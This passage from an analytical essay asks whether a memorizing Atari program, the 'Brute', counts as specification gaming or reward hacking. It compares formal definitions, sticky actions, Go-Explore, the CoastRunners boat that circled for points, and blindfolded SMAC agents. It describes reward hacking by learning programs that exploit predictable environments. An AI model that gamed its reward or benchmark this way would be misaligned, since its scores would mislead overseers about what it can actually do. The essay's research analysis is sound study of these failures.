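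Lehman and colleagues replied a week after their announcement. They agreed that a finished program should handle randomness, but disputed that it must always face randomness while it learns. Many real problems have simulators, which people can make deterministic. If a robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they argued, nobody should care that its training began in a deterministic simulation. A program must learn with randomness from the start only when no simulator exists. They asked which of these situations Montezuma's Revenge was meant to represent, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two.

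Lehman and colleagues also tested their networks with sticky actions. The average score fell from 469,209 to 72,543 for the networks whose search had used knowledge of the game, and from 35,410 to 19,540 for the others. The networks had depended heavily on the game's predictability, even though they took the screen as input. After the researchers added sticky actions to the second phase, the averages rose to 281,264 and 33,836. This addressed Irpan's complaint about the comparison, but not the objection to a deterministic search.

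Some theory supports solving a problem first and making the solution robust later. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a procedure that plans a fixed sequence as if there were no noise and then adds corrections for small deviations. The procedure's expected cost differs from the best possible by an error of order ε⁴, where ε is the size of the noise, so halving the noise would make the error about sixteen times smaller. However, the result holds only near the planned path, so it does not cover large disturbances. It also assumes that small changes in an action have small effects, which is often untrue in a game where the player can die by moving one frame late.

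*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the later paper on Go-Explore, contains a rough test of how often the archer's problem comes up. It reports scores for eleven difficult Atari games, both for the sequences from the first phase and for the networks, which played with sticky actions. The networks scored higher than the sequences in seven games, the same in Freeway and lower in three. The largest drop was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the best sequences there may have relied on feats that noise made impossible, or the noise may have made the game harder. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because each learned from the sequences of ten separate searches and could follow the best of them.

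Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky sequence may be impossible to repeat reliably in a random environment, although they say this wasn't a major obstacle in their experiments. They also built a version of Go-Explore that trains a network to return to earlier situations instead of loading saved states, so it can handle randomness throughout training. With knowledge of the game built in, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, well above earlier programs, while the version that searched a deterministic game averaged 1,731,645. The first score was still rising when training ended, so the true gap may be smaller, but the deterministic search evidently helped a lot.

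## What was the intended task, and who decides?

At least four groups have wanted something from the Atari games in the ALE: the programmers who wrote them, Bellemare and colleagues who built the ALE around them, other researchers who train agents on it, and the wider public who read the scores. A memorized run can satisfy one group and disappoint another, so whether it is specification gaming depends on whose intentions count.

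### The people who wrote the games

The game programmers couldn't have had learning programs in mind, but their code is some evidence of what they wanted. Hausknecht and Stone describe how some of them used the player's delay at the title screen as a source of randomness, which they wouldn't have done unless they wanted the game to vary. A memorized run removes that variety.

However, if the game programmers' wishes determined the intended task, a lot of ordinary ALE research would be illegitimate too. Bellemare and colleagues tested a planner called UCT, which mostly searches the moves that look promising. It took about 15 seconds to choose each move, while a human player would have had a twelfth of a second. One of their learning programs read the console's memory instead of the screen. The programmers surely intended neither, but researchers accept both as ways of studying the games.

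Machado and colleagues appeal to the purpose of the games when they warn that an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what human players would consider the main goal. They conclude that the score is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", but still use it because it is the most common measure.

### What the ALE's builders wrote in 2013

The builders stated their purpose in print two years before they published the Brute. Besides general competency, they wanted test problems that were "representative of settings that might be faced in practice". This requirement counts against memorized runs, because practical settings rarely repeat exactly.

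Bellemare and colleagues also held out 50 games for testing, picked at random from 123 candidates. Researchers were to tune their methods on five other games first. This limited the choices researchers could tailor to the test games, such as how fast a program learns or how it encodes the screen, but it didn't stop the program from memorizing those games. The program still learned each test game by playing it for 5,000 episodes, and its score was its average over the next 500 episodes of the same game, so the Brute could follow the whole procedure without breaking a rule.

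Bellemare and colleagues also allowed some use of predictability. The ALE can save and restore the state of a game, a feature they offered for research on planning. They concluded that a perfect model of the game would not make planning trivial, because the games have too many states to search. The planning method UCT scored 290,700 in Asterix, while the best learning program scored 987. They treated planning and learning as different problems, and their learning programs had no model of the game.

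The Brute has features of both categories. It searches for a good sequence, as a planner does, but it needs only the reset that every learning program gets, so it would count as a learner under the 2013 procedure.

The test procedure offers some evidence that the builders expected learners to behave differently. Averaging 500 episodes is pointless for a list of moves that earns the same score every time, but it makes sense for the builders' own programs, which chose a random action 5 percent of the time. But the builders also noticed that a "degenerate agent" could make a game of Tennis last forever by refusing to serve, so they let researchers set a maximum episode length. Their test procedure had no similar safeguard against replaying a memorized game.

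### What researchers said about memorization

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the learning program DQN, describes the task in two ways. It defines the agent's goal as choosing actions that maximize future rewards. It also stresses that DQN learned from the video, the rewards, the end-of-game signal and the set of possible actions, "just as a human player would". A memorized list of actions can meet the first description but not the second.

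"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared DQN with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a separate neural network for each game. According to the paper, HyperNEAT relied heavily on finding a deterministic sequence that was a "successful exploit", and its strategies probably wouldn't work under random disturbances. The paper therefore listed only HyperNEAT's best single episode for each game. DQN made 5 percent of its moves at random, and its average score was still higher than HyperNEAT's best in six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where HyperNEAT's best score was 1,720 and DQN's best was 1,075.

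Mnih and colleagues had little need to excuse their results by calling a rival's method an exploit, since DQN was winning on almost every game, though it is reasonable to be suspicious of such a claim. They had also made a small exception for Space Invaders. DQN normally chose an action every four frames, but the blinking lasers were invisible at that rate, so they changed the interval to three. HyperNEAT's score of 1,720 came from a version that recognized objects its developers had identified by hand. Both were the kind of tailoring to individual games that the ALE's builders wanted to avoid, and Mnih and colleagues called neither an exploit.

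Their paper also mentions the Brute's basic idea, estimating the value of every history separately, but they dismiss it as "totally impractical" because it doesn't generalize. They considered only whether the approach would work, not whether it would be legitimate. The Brute later showed that it could work in a deterministic game.

HyperNEAT's developers also worried about memorization. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) replaced the game screen with random noise that was the same in every episode. The noise contained no information about the game, so a network could use it only to track time and learn which move to make at each moment. They called this a "sanity check" that networks shown the real game were doing more than memorizing. They also note that the latest version of the ALE could start games from a random state.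 Their paper is dated January 2014, so the concern about determinism predates the published Brute.

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone asked other researchers whether an agent that memorizes many deterministic games can be considered general, and whether to distinguish between agents that memorize sequences and agents that don't. They left both questions open, though they suggested that two-player games might be the best solution in the long run, because the other player would supply the randomness.

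The answer to the first question depends on whether "general" describes the method or what it learns. The Brute is a fairly general method, since it did well on most of the games without knowing anything about them in advance. But what it learns is extremely narrow, because it finds only one way through one game from one starting point. Bellemare and colleagues wrote mainly about general algorithms, which favours the Brute. However, the Brute generalizes across Atari games only because they all let it repeat an exact sequence of states and actions. Machado and colleagues argue that its approach is unlikely to succeed outside the ALE, because most problems of interest don't allow this.

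### What readers take from a score

Readers don't set the task, but a score can mislead them about how an agent performed it. Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout, where an expert human player scored 31. Readers will naturally assume that both were reacting to the ball, and in this case they were. If an agent had scored 168 by replaying memorized moves, the comparison would still have been accurate, but readers would have been wrong to assume that the agent was reacting to the ball.

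Clear labels would prevent most of this confusion. Mnih and colleagues separated the best single episodes from the averages in their table and explained why. Machado and colleagues complain that many later papers compared results from different test procedures without clearly saying so. If a reader misunderstands a score, that may be a good reason to criticize how it was reported, but it doesn't make a legitimate run illegitimate.

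The ALE's builders have the best claim to decide what it is for, because they published its purpose and other researchers adopted the platform knowing that purpose. Someone who wants to use it for something else, such as finding the best possible sequence of moves, can do so if they state that aim.

### Did the intention come after the result?

A defender of the Brute could object that researchers asked for a high score in a game, and said they wanted something else only after a crude program achieved one. If people can redefine a task whenever they dislike the winner, any solution could later be disqualified.

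Some evidence supports this objection. The 2013 procedure didn't forbid memorization, and two years later Hausknecht and Stone were still asking whether it mattered. Researchers also often ignored the builders' written rule to tune methods on only the five training games. Machado and colleagues report that some tuned theirs on the whole set of games, or even on each game separately. Given this, it seems unfair to hold the Brute to an unwritten rule against memorization.

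People often rely on assumptions without stating them. Suppose a driving examiner always uses the same route, and a candidate passes by memorizing every turn of the wheel and driving blindfolded on an empty road. The examiner never said that candidates had to look where they were going, but would certainly have said so if asked. But if the examiner decided that last month's candidates should have failed for not parking in reverse, which was never part of the test, that would be a new rule.

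One way to tell the two apart is to look at what people wrote and did before the unwelcome result. The builders aimed for general competency and wanted realistic problems, which both suggest an unstated assumption. Their use of averages over many episodes is weaker evidence for one, because averaging was standard practice. An early statement from the builders that memorized runs were a good way to play would be strong evidence against such an assumption. Their support for planning is the closest thing to such a statement, but they treated planning as a separate problem.

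It also matters whether the people who stood to lose by the assumption accepted it. HyperNEAT's developers did, since they tested their own networks for memorization. Some of the environment's builders wrote the Brute themselves, and it beat the learning methods they were trying to encourage.

Another test is whether the later rule affects other programs' scores. After adding sticky actions, Machado and colleagues compared the scores of two learning methods with earlier published results. They noticed lower scores in only three of 60 games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This suggests that the new rule didn't change the task much for programs that responded to the screen. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose sticky actions partly to keep the task similar for such programs.

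On balance, the builders didn't invent their purpose to discredit memorizing programs, though they worked out its implications for those programs later. The requirement to cope with random disturbances was new, so it would be unfair to say that earlier programs broke it. Their scores were still poor evidence of general competency.

### The contestant who memorized the board

CBS faced a similar problem in 1984 with its game show *Press Your Luck*. Contestants answered questions to earn spins on a board with 18 squares. A light jumped around the board until the player pressed a button. The player then won whatever was on the lit square, unless it was a Whammy, a cartoon creature that took away all the player's winnings.

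The light always followed one of five patterns, though it seemed to move at random. Michael Larson, an ice cream truck driver from Ohio, discovered this by studying videotapes of the show. He also noticed that two squares never contained a Whammy, as Damn Interesting's *Who Wants to Be a Thousandaire* (2011) recounts. His former partner recalls in This American Life's *Million Dollar Idea* that Larson practised with the pause button on his video recorder until he could stop the light wherever he wanted.

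In the studio, Larson hit a Whammy on his first spin, then won $110,237, a record for a single episode of any American game show. Priceonomics calculates that the chance of avoiding the Whammy 45 times in a row by luck is (5/6)^45, or about 0.027 percent.

Darlene Lieblich Tipton was in the control room to make sure the game was fair. She told This American Life that people asked her whether they could stop it, but "we had no rule against what he was doing". The network's standards department was sure he had cheated, and CBS at first didn't want to pay, according to TV Insider's *The 10 Biggest Game Show Scandals Ever*. Michael Brockman, the head of daytime programming, remembers asking, "How did he cheat? He beat the system."

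Executives went through the tape frame by frame and found nothing wrong. Priceonomics quotes one of them as saying that Larson had broken no rules, had played fairly and was an eligible contestant. The public radio station WYSU (2025) also reports that CBS decided he hadn't technically cheated and let him keep the money. The network then increased the number of patterns from five to 32 and, according to Priceonomics, installed a much better randomizer.

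As in the ALE, what looked unpredictable was a fixed sequence that a patient player could learn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘scandal’ that wasn't*, CBS knew about the weakness beforehand and ignored it, but Tipton said that people in the control room hadn't thought it possible to aim for a square. Both accounts could be true if CBS knew that the patterns repeated but assumed that nobody could exploit them. Mnih and colleagues made a similar mistake about learning each history separately.

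Larson's method was less open-loop than the Brute's. He had to watch the light to recognize the pattern and time his press, so he was more like a program that handles random starts by memorizing a sequence for each one. Adding patterns or starts gave players more to memorize but didn't make memorization impossible. Larson also needed quick reflexes and had to succeed in a single appearance, while the Brute could restart the game thousands of times.

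Larson almost certainly knew that the producers wanted the light to be unpredictable. At his audition, he presented himself as an unemployed fan of the show who had borrowed the bus fare to get there. When the host asked why he had kept going, he said that "it felt right" and that he still had spins left. CBS paid him anyway, so his knowledge and his silence didn't change the ruling. The Brute had no information about anyone's intentions. Its designers knew what was intended, but they published what it did and why it worked, so nobody was deceived.

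The ruling only partly supports the Brute's defenders, because CBS was deciding whether it owed a contestant money. The game's rules were the right standard for that, and it was fair for the network to pay for a gap in them. Researchers looking at an Atari score have to decide what it shows about a program's abilities, and the absence of a rule against memorization doesn't help them do that. Tipton treated the two questions separately, accepting that Larson had won within the rules while also saying that his streak wasn't luck.

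## Do the definitions of specification gaming and reward hacking cover it?

In 2016, OpenAI trained a learning program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's blog post *faulty reward functions* describes how the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

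Researchers who disagree about how to define specification gaming all use this boat as an example of it. Victoria Krakovna, who keeps a well-known list of such cases, called it "a classic example" in a blog post that Kotaku quotes. She admitted that the category was "somewhat vague" and said she meant it to cover clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. Dharna and colleagues also use the boat, though they wrongly call CoastRunners an Atari game. The copy of OpenAI's post in the AI Incident Database shows that the experiment used OpenAI's own Universe software, not the Atari-based ALE.

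The fault in CoastRunners is what the program got points for. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for steps toward the real goal. They note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives the boat points for reaching a better position and takes away the same number for going back, so a full circle earns nothing.

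Changing the reward would not help with a memorized run of Space Invaders, because the designers wanted to give points for shooting aliens. Sticky actions do ruin the memorized run, but they would probably make little difference to the boat, provided it steers by what is on the screen. Whether a definition covers both cases therefore depends largely on whether it includes faults in the environment as well as in the reward.

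### Faults in the environment

Krakovna and colleagues' definition covers exploits of the training environment, since they count the environment as part of the specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that had to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. They argue that the problem in such cases is "a failure of abstraction" and not the bug itself. The designers relied on some fact about the world that their simulation left out, often one they had never thought of.

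This describes the ALE rather well, even though its determinism isn't a bug. The ALE leaves out the human player's uneven timing, which used to make the games vary. Anyone who took a high score in the ALE as a sign of skill assumed either that the games still varied or that their lack of variation didn't matter.

Krakovna and colleagues' definition covers the memorized run if the intended outcome was a program that can play the game, but not if it was a high score in one fixed game. The published aims of the ALE's builders favour the first interpretation.

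The definition is about "behaviour", but a program that watches the screen might press exactly the same buttons as the memorized list, and nobody would call that specification gaming. For the definition to cover the list but not the program, "behaviour" has to include what each would do if the game went differently. The boat doesn't raise this difficulty, because one episode is enough to show that it isn't racing.

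Dharna and colleagues use a looser definition, in which reward hacking is an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Only the method has to be unintended. If "unintended" means "unforeseen", the memorized run qualifies, but so does AlphaGo's Move 37, which they present as a triumph. They must therefore mean a method that the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Whether the ALE's builders would have ruled out memorization again depends on what they wanted.

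### Sorting cases by how people fixed them

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed, and researchers generally have to change it. In the other, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has too few constraints, and researchers usually have to fix a bug or enforce a rule they had left unstated. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together make up the task.

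Dharna and colleagues sometimes classify a case by how the problem was fixed. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized players for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say this case could easily have been classified under flawed rewards, but they placed it under environments because the researchers had changed both the environment and the reward.

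By this method, the memorized Atari run belongs with the under-constrained environments, because sticky actions change how the game responds to the joystick but not the scoring.

However, this method can put the same fault in either group, because a fault may have several repairs and people choose between them partly for convenience. OpenAI could have stopped the boat from circling by rewarding it for finishing or by preventing the targets from reappearing, and the choice would have determined the group. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they note that the boat might never have circled if the course had been laid out differently. A repair also doesn't prove that anything was broken. The ALE's maintainers still offer the deterministic version, and someone who studies planning has no reason to want it fixed.

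Other recent definitions are narrower. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, limits reward hacking to exploiting "a loophole in the reward function" instead of solving the intended task. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for giving users network coverage and hovers near them until its battery is dangerously low. The memorized run doesn't fit this definition, since the reward function has no loophole. But the book also advises researchers to record a measure of the real task separately from the training reward. A researcher who did this by logging scores with sticky actions alongside the ordinary scores would still notice the problem.

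*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, but also lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Another kind is exploiting bugs in the environment. The memorized run would be an example of this if determinism were a bug, but the original games were also predictable for any player who could repeat the same moves on the same frames.

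### Two rewards in one game

A formal definition might avoid these arguments about words. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first one. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0), even though the owner values it less (1 versus 2).

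Two reward functions are hackable if they disagree in this way about any two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals a policy earns under each reward. One reward is usually the proxy, the measurable quantity that the program optimizes, and the other is the true reward, which captures what the designers want.

Under this definition, if the set contains every possible policy, including those that make random choices, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict standard because nobody can reliably predict which policies a learning program will try on its way to a higher reward. The definition applies to a pair of rewards, not to a program's behavior, so a proxy can be hackable before anyone has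 hacked it.

Both rewards have to apply in the same environment, which is a difficulty for the Atari case because it has one reward and two environments. The ALE gives the same points for the same events with or without sticky actions, and only the game's response to the joystick differs.

Could there be some other true reward, not yet written down, that would expose the memorized run in the deterministic game? The mathematics in the paper gives a fairly decisive answer. A policy's total can be written as

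J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so (with later occasions counting for less if the reward is discounted). In a deterministic game, a program that watches the screen and makes no random choices has the same F as a list that copies its button presses, so the two earn the same total whatever R is. A researcher who prefers the program that watches has a preference that no reward function for that game can express.

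Researchers could get around this by adding information to the state. Skalse and colleagues mention that a reward function can forbid a program from tampering with its own reward signal if the state records the effects of tampering. Similarly, researchers could penalize memorization if the state recorded whether a program had used the screen, but the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory contain no such record.

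The same obstacle affects a recent method for repairing rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. Designers may underestimate how small rewards add up, as when a racing program loops through checkpoints, or they may not foresee which actions will earn the most reward, such as exploiting a bug. The method shows people pairs of recorded runs, asks which they prefer, and uses the answers to correct the reward for particular transitions between states.

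This could work for CoastRunners, where a correction could lower the reward for hitting targets repeatedly. But it couldn't distinguish a memorized list from the program it copies, because the two recordings would be identical. Nobody would have a reason to prefer one, and any correction would affect both equally.

### One reward in two games

A definition that fits the Atari case has to keep the reward fixed and vary the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains one. The paper is about programs that plan or train in an inaccurate model of the world, and it mentions speedrunning in video games as an example of what a poor approximation can allow. Two transition models T and T′, which describe how the world responds to actions, are exploitable if there are two policies for which

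J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The formula has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' formula, but with two environments instead of two rewards. The paper calls this "model exploitation" and uses "reward hacking" only for the case with two rewards.

To apply the definition, someone has to decide which environment represents what the designers cared about. The obvious choice is to treat the deterministic score as the proxy and the score with sticky actions as a stand-in for the intended measure, although coping with occasional late joystick moves is only a small part of general competency. The scores from Machado and colleagues then show whether the Brute and DQN switch order between the two measures. The table gives the Brute's lead over DQN in points, with a minus sign where DQN was ahead.

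| Game | Brute's lead, no noise | Brute's lead, sticky actions | Does the order reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,408 | −2,815 | Yes |
| Beam Rider | −3,555 | −4,124 | No |
| Freeway | −31.1 | −31.6 | No |
| Seaquest | −776 | −1,350 | No |
| Space Invaders | 759 | −539 | Yes |

The order reverses in Asterix and Space Invaders. In the other three games, DQN was ahead in both versions.

This tests the definition only loosely. The definition compares the same two policies in both environments, but Machado and colleagues retrained every program for the noisy games, so the table strictly shows a reversal between two algorithms rather than two policies.

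Hausknecht and Stone came closer to the right test when they added noise to finished networks, but they combined their results for 61 games, so readers can't tell in which games the order changed. A direct test would replay the Brute's best Asterix sequence with sticky actions and check whether it scores less than DQN's 3,123. It almost certainly would, but Machado and colleagues don't report trying this.

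The result also depends on which rival the Brute faces. In Seaquest, sticky actions cost it 87 percent of its score, so it clearly relied on determinism there too. The order didn't reverse only because DQN was already ahead. A weaker rival gives a different answer. Bellemare and colleagues found that holding down the best single input in Seaquest scored 160, and sticky actions hardly affect a policy that never changes its input. The Brute scored 621 without noise and 81 with it, so it goes from well above this policy to well below it. (The two scores come from different experiments, so the comparison is approximate.)

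A bigger weakness is that almost any two environments are exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the set of policies is rich enough, two transition models always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. This is true even if the set contains only policies that are close to the best. We therefore learn very little about the ALE from the fact that its two versions are exploitable.

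The paper offers a graded version, in which a reversal counts only if both gaps are larger than some amount ε. The reversal between the Brute and DQN counts for any ε below 2,815 points in Asterix and below 539 in Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, Sarsa(λ), the other learning method, was also 50 points ahead of DQN without noise and 104 behind with it. Nobody thinks Sarsa(λ) was gaming anything, so it is useful that a threshold of 100 points would exclude its reversal while keeping the Brute's. But the definition doesn't specify a threshold, and it would be easy to pick one that gives the desired verdict.

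The paper also gives a formula for how far ahead a program can plan before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. It uses the largest difference, δ, between the chances that the two environments assign to what happens next. For sticky actions at the recommended setting, δ is about 0.25. If ε is the most that a player can earn in one step, the formula gives

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2 = (2 + √16) / 2 = 3

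with ε counted as 1. The guarantee therefore runs out after about three steps, while an Atari episode can last for thousands. This doesn't prove that large reversals will happen in any particular game, but it means that a one-in-four chance of a repeated move is far too large a change for the theory to rule them out.

The result can still be called reward hacking, because the paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. The proof constructs a second reward for the original environment. In Asterix, this reward would be positive for states and actions typical of DQN's play and negative for those typical of the Brute's, so it would rank DQN higher even without noise. This satisfies the formula, but nobody would want such a reward, since it favors playing like DQN rather than coping with the unexpected. The construction also fails for a list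 of actions that copies a program exactly, because the positive and negative rewards cancel out.

### Worse than what?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition from Skalse and colleagues too restrictive, because hardly any realistic proxy could pass it. They start from a reference policy (their own term is "base policy"), which represents the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward when the reference policy is in control. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

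J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

In one of their experiments, a program controls a few of the cars in simulated traffic. The true reward depends on journey times, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The program learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which let the cars already on the motorway go faster but left the others waiting indefinitely. Its true reward was about −57,000, compared with −2,280 for simulated human driving.

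Like Skalse and colleagues, they assume a single environment. Under a strict application of their definition, no policy in the ALE counts as hacking, because the proxy and the true reward give the same points for the same events. The two are perfectly correlated, and a policy that beats the reference on one also beats it on the other. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on the same definition and train programs to do well under the worst true reward that would still correlate with the proxy. They too vary the reward but not the environment.

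One way to adapt the definition is to use the score with sticky actions as the true reward. Whether the Brute counts as hacking then depends on the reference policy. In Asterix, the Brute scored 308, so it is hacking if the reference is DQN (3,123), the human beginner (620), or the best single input (650). But Bellemare and colleagues also tested a player that pressed a random input on every frame, and it scored 288. With that player as the reference, the Brute is not hacking.

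Those 20 points mean very little, because the random player's score comes from a different procedure, without sticky actions. *Atari-5* (2022), a paper on finding a small set of games to represent the whole collection, lists a standard random score of 210 for Asterix and 364 for Beam Rider, where the Brute scored 428 with sticky actions. On these figures, the Brute with sticky actions is hardly better than random play.

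Laidlaw and colleagues would presumably not choose a random player as the reference, since designers don't usually have random behaviour in mind. The people who chose game scores to measure performance were thinking of players who respond to the screen, whether human or not. A beginner or a learning program is therefore a better reference, and with either as the reference, the memorized run is reward hacking.

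However, this threshold on the true reward can't distinguish a program that exploits a loophole from one that hasn't learned much, unless someone also checks that the program did well on the proxy. With DQN as the reference, Sarsa(λ) would count as hacking in Beam Rider merely because it played worse, scoring 1,851 with sticky actions to DQN's 4,552.

The choice of reference also matters outside games. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that comparing a program with the best possible one can't separate harmful results from merely suboptimal ones. It proposes comparing the program with what would have happened if nobody had deployed one. By that measure, a memorized Atari run does no harm, since a few hundred points in Asterix are at least as good as an unplayed game. The comparison suits a paper about catastrophe, but a learning program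 that had learned almost nothing would also count as harmless.

### A broken sequence doesn't pursue the wrong goal

People could easily confuse what happens to a memorized run with goal misgeneralization, another way for a program to do well in training and badly afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a failure in which a program keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, the program might still avoid obstacles skilfully while heading for the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts an experiment in which a program kept competently collecting keys in a new setting, although most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes.

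A program that has memorized a run of Space Invaders does nothing competently once the timing slips. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls this kind of failure capability misgeneralization. Whether a program fails this way or has the wrong goal affects the remedy. A better model of the world will probably make a program that plans with it more capable, but if the program has the wrong goal, it will then pursue that goal more effectively. A program that merely memorized its moves has no such goal, so practice in a noisy game can only help.

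The formal definition in *CoinRun* (2023) blurs this distinction. Under it, goal misgeneralization occurs when a program acts as if it were maximizing some other reward in both the training and test environments, and this looks like maximizing the true reward only in training. A memorized list of button presses could trivially meet that condition, because it maximizes a reward that gives one point for each press that matches the list, whatever the game does. The accompanying description rules this out by requiring the program to "act capably". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a similar requirement in its definition. In the new setting, the program must still have the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal, and a list of button presses doesn't have them.

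The boat's behavior in CoastRunners isn't goal misgeneralization either, because the boat earned its high score by doing what the reward encouraged, in the same game it had trained on.

The table gives each definition's verdict on a memorized sequence in the deterministic ALE.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues | Covered | The designers wanted a program that can play the game, not one high score |
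| Reward hacking, Dharna and colleagues | Covered, as a fault in the environment | The designers would have ruled out memorization |
| Reward hacking, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Not covered | The loophole must be in the reward function |
| Exploiting environmental bugs, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* | Probably not covered | Determinism is not a bug |
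| Hackable rewards, Skalse and colleagues | Not covered | Both rewards apply in the same environment |
| Model exploitation, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* | Covered in Asterix and Space Invaders, if the ranking of algorithms also holds for fixed policies | The noisy game stands for what the designers wanted, and DQN is the rival |
| Reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues | Not covered as written; covered if the noisy score is the true reward | The reference policy is better than random play |
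| Goal misgeneralization, *Goal Misgeneralization* | Not covered | The program must stay capable in the new setting |

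## Is the fault in the benchmark?

The researchers who built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) blamed their own software. In 2015, the year they published the Brute's scores, they called trajectory optimization of this kind "detrimental to ALE's purpose" and changed the platform. Since version 0.5.0, ALE has used sticky actions by default, which occasionally repeat the previous joystick move. The Farama Foundation says the default rate of 25 percent is the highest at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

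Machado and colleagues made the complaint more precise in 2018, writing that the deterministic ALE did not effectively distinguish programs with robust closed-loop policies from "brittle memorization-based agents". Three of the ALE's four original builders co-wrote that paper, as did Matthew Hausknecht, who had already shown how fragile his own evolved networks were.

Their complaint is about validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. In Asterix without noise, the Brute outscored both learning programs, so no pass mark could pass the learners and fail the Brute. With sticky actions, a pass mark of 1,000 points would do this. The deterministic version of Freeway looked valid only because nobody had yet tried a good enough search. The Brute hardly scored there, so a score of 30 looked like good evidence of skill, but the stored sequences from Go-Explore,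 a later and better search method, did as well as its trained networks.

Machine learning researchers would call the Brute's behaviour overfitting, which means learning details of particular examples that don't carry over to new ones. They normally detect it by testing a program on examples it didn't train on. A single deterministic Atari game provided no such examples, because every test episode started and unfolded exactly like the training episodes.

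### Playing StarCraft blindfolded

Researchers found a similar flaw in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) by building players that couldn't see the game. SMAC consists of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit in a team and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. By 2022, the best programs won most of the battles almost every time.

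Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, with and without a blindfold. The ordinary versions received the usual information about nearby units. The blindfolded versions received only the number of the unit they were controlling and the time elapsed, so the most they could learn was a timetable of moves. (Both kinds could draw on the full state of the battle during training, as is normal in this field, but not during play.)

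The blindfolded MAPPO did as well as the ordinary one in four of the battles. In two others, where the enemy outnumbered its team by 9 to 8 and 30 to 27, it did much worse than the ordinary one but still won often. It learned nothing in the battle 2c_vs_64zg, but the blindfolded QMIX did well there. Only four battles were too hard for both blindfolded algorithms.

In a second test, the researchers took an ordinary trained QMIX and tried to predict its running estimate of the reward still to come, using only the time elapsed in the battle. The error was 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate for most of a battle and peaked at about 15 percent. Other information about the battle therefore added little, even for a program that had access to it, because the battles went much the same way each time.

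Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the units and their starting positions before each battle. It also gives each type of unit its proper sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range. A program based on MAPPO that could not see the battlefield failed to learn a good policy for any of the new battles.

Random starts worked better in SMACv2 than in Atari, where Machado and colleagues found them inadequate, partly because SMACv2 has many more possible starts. A program can memorize a separate sequence of actions for each of 31 delays in Atari, but SMACv2 has far too many combinations of units and positions for that. The blindfolded program also couldn't see which start it had been given. A fairer counterpart to the Brute would look once at the opening positions and then play the rest of the battle blind. Ellis and colleagues didn't test such a program, but it would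 need a good plan for positions it had never met, which it couldn't get from memory alone.

SMACv2 was also much harder for programs that received observations, a far larger change in difficulty than sticky actions had made to Atari games. These programs won roughly half of the evenly matched battles and very few of those in which the enemy had extra units, so it is hard to tell how much of the earlier success in SMAC came from repetition and how much from easy battles.

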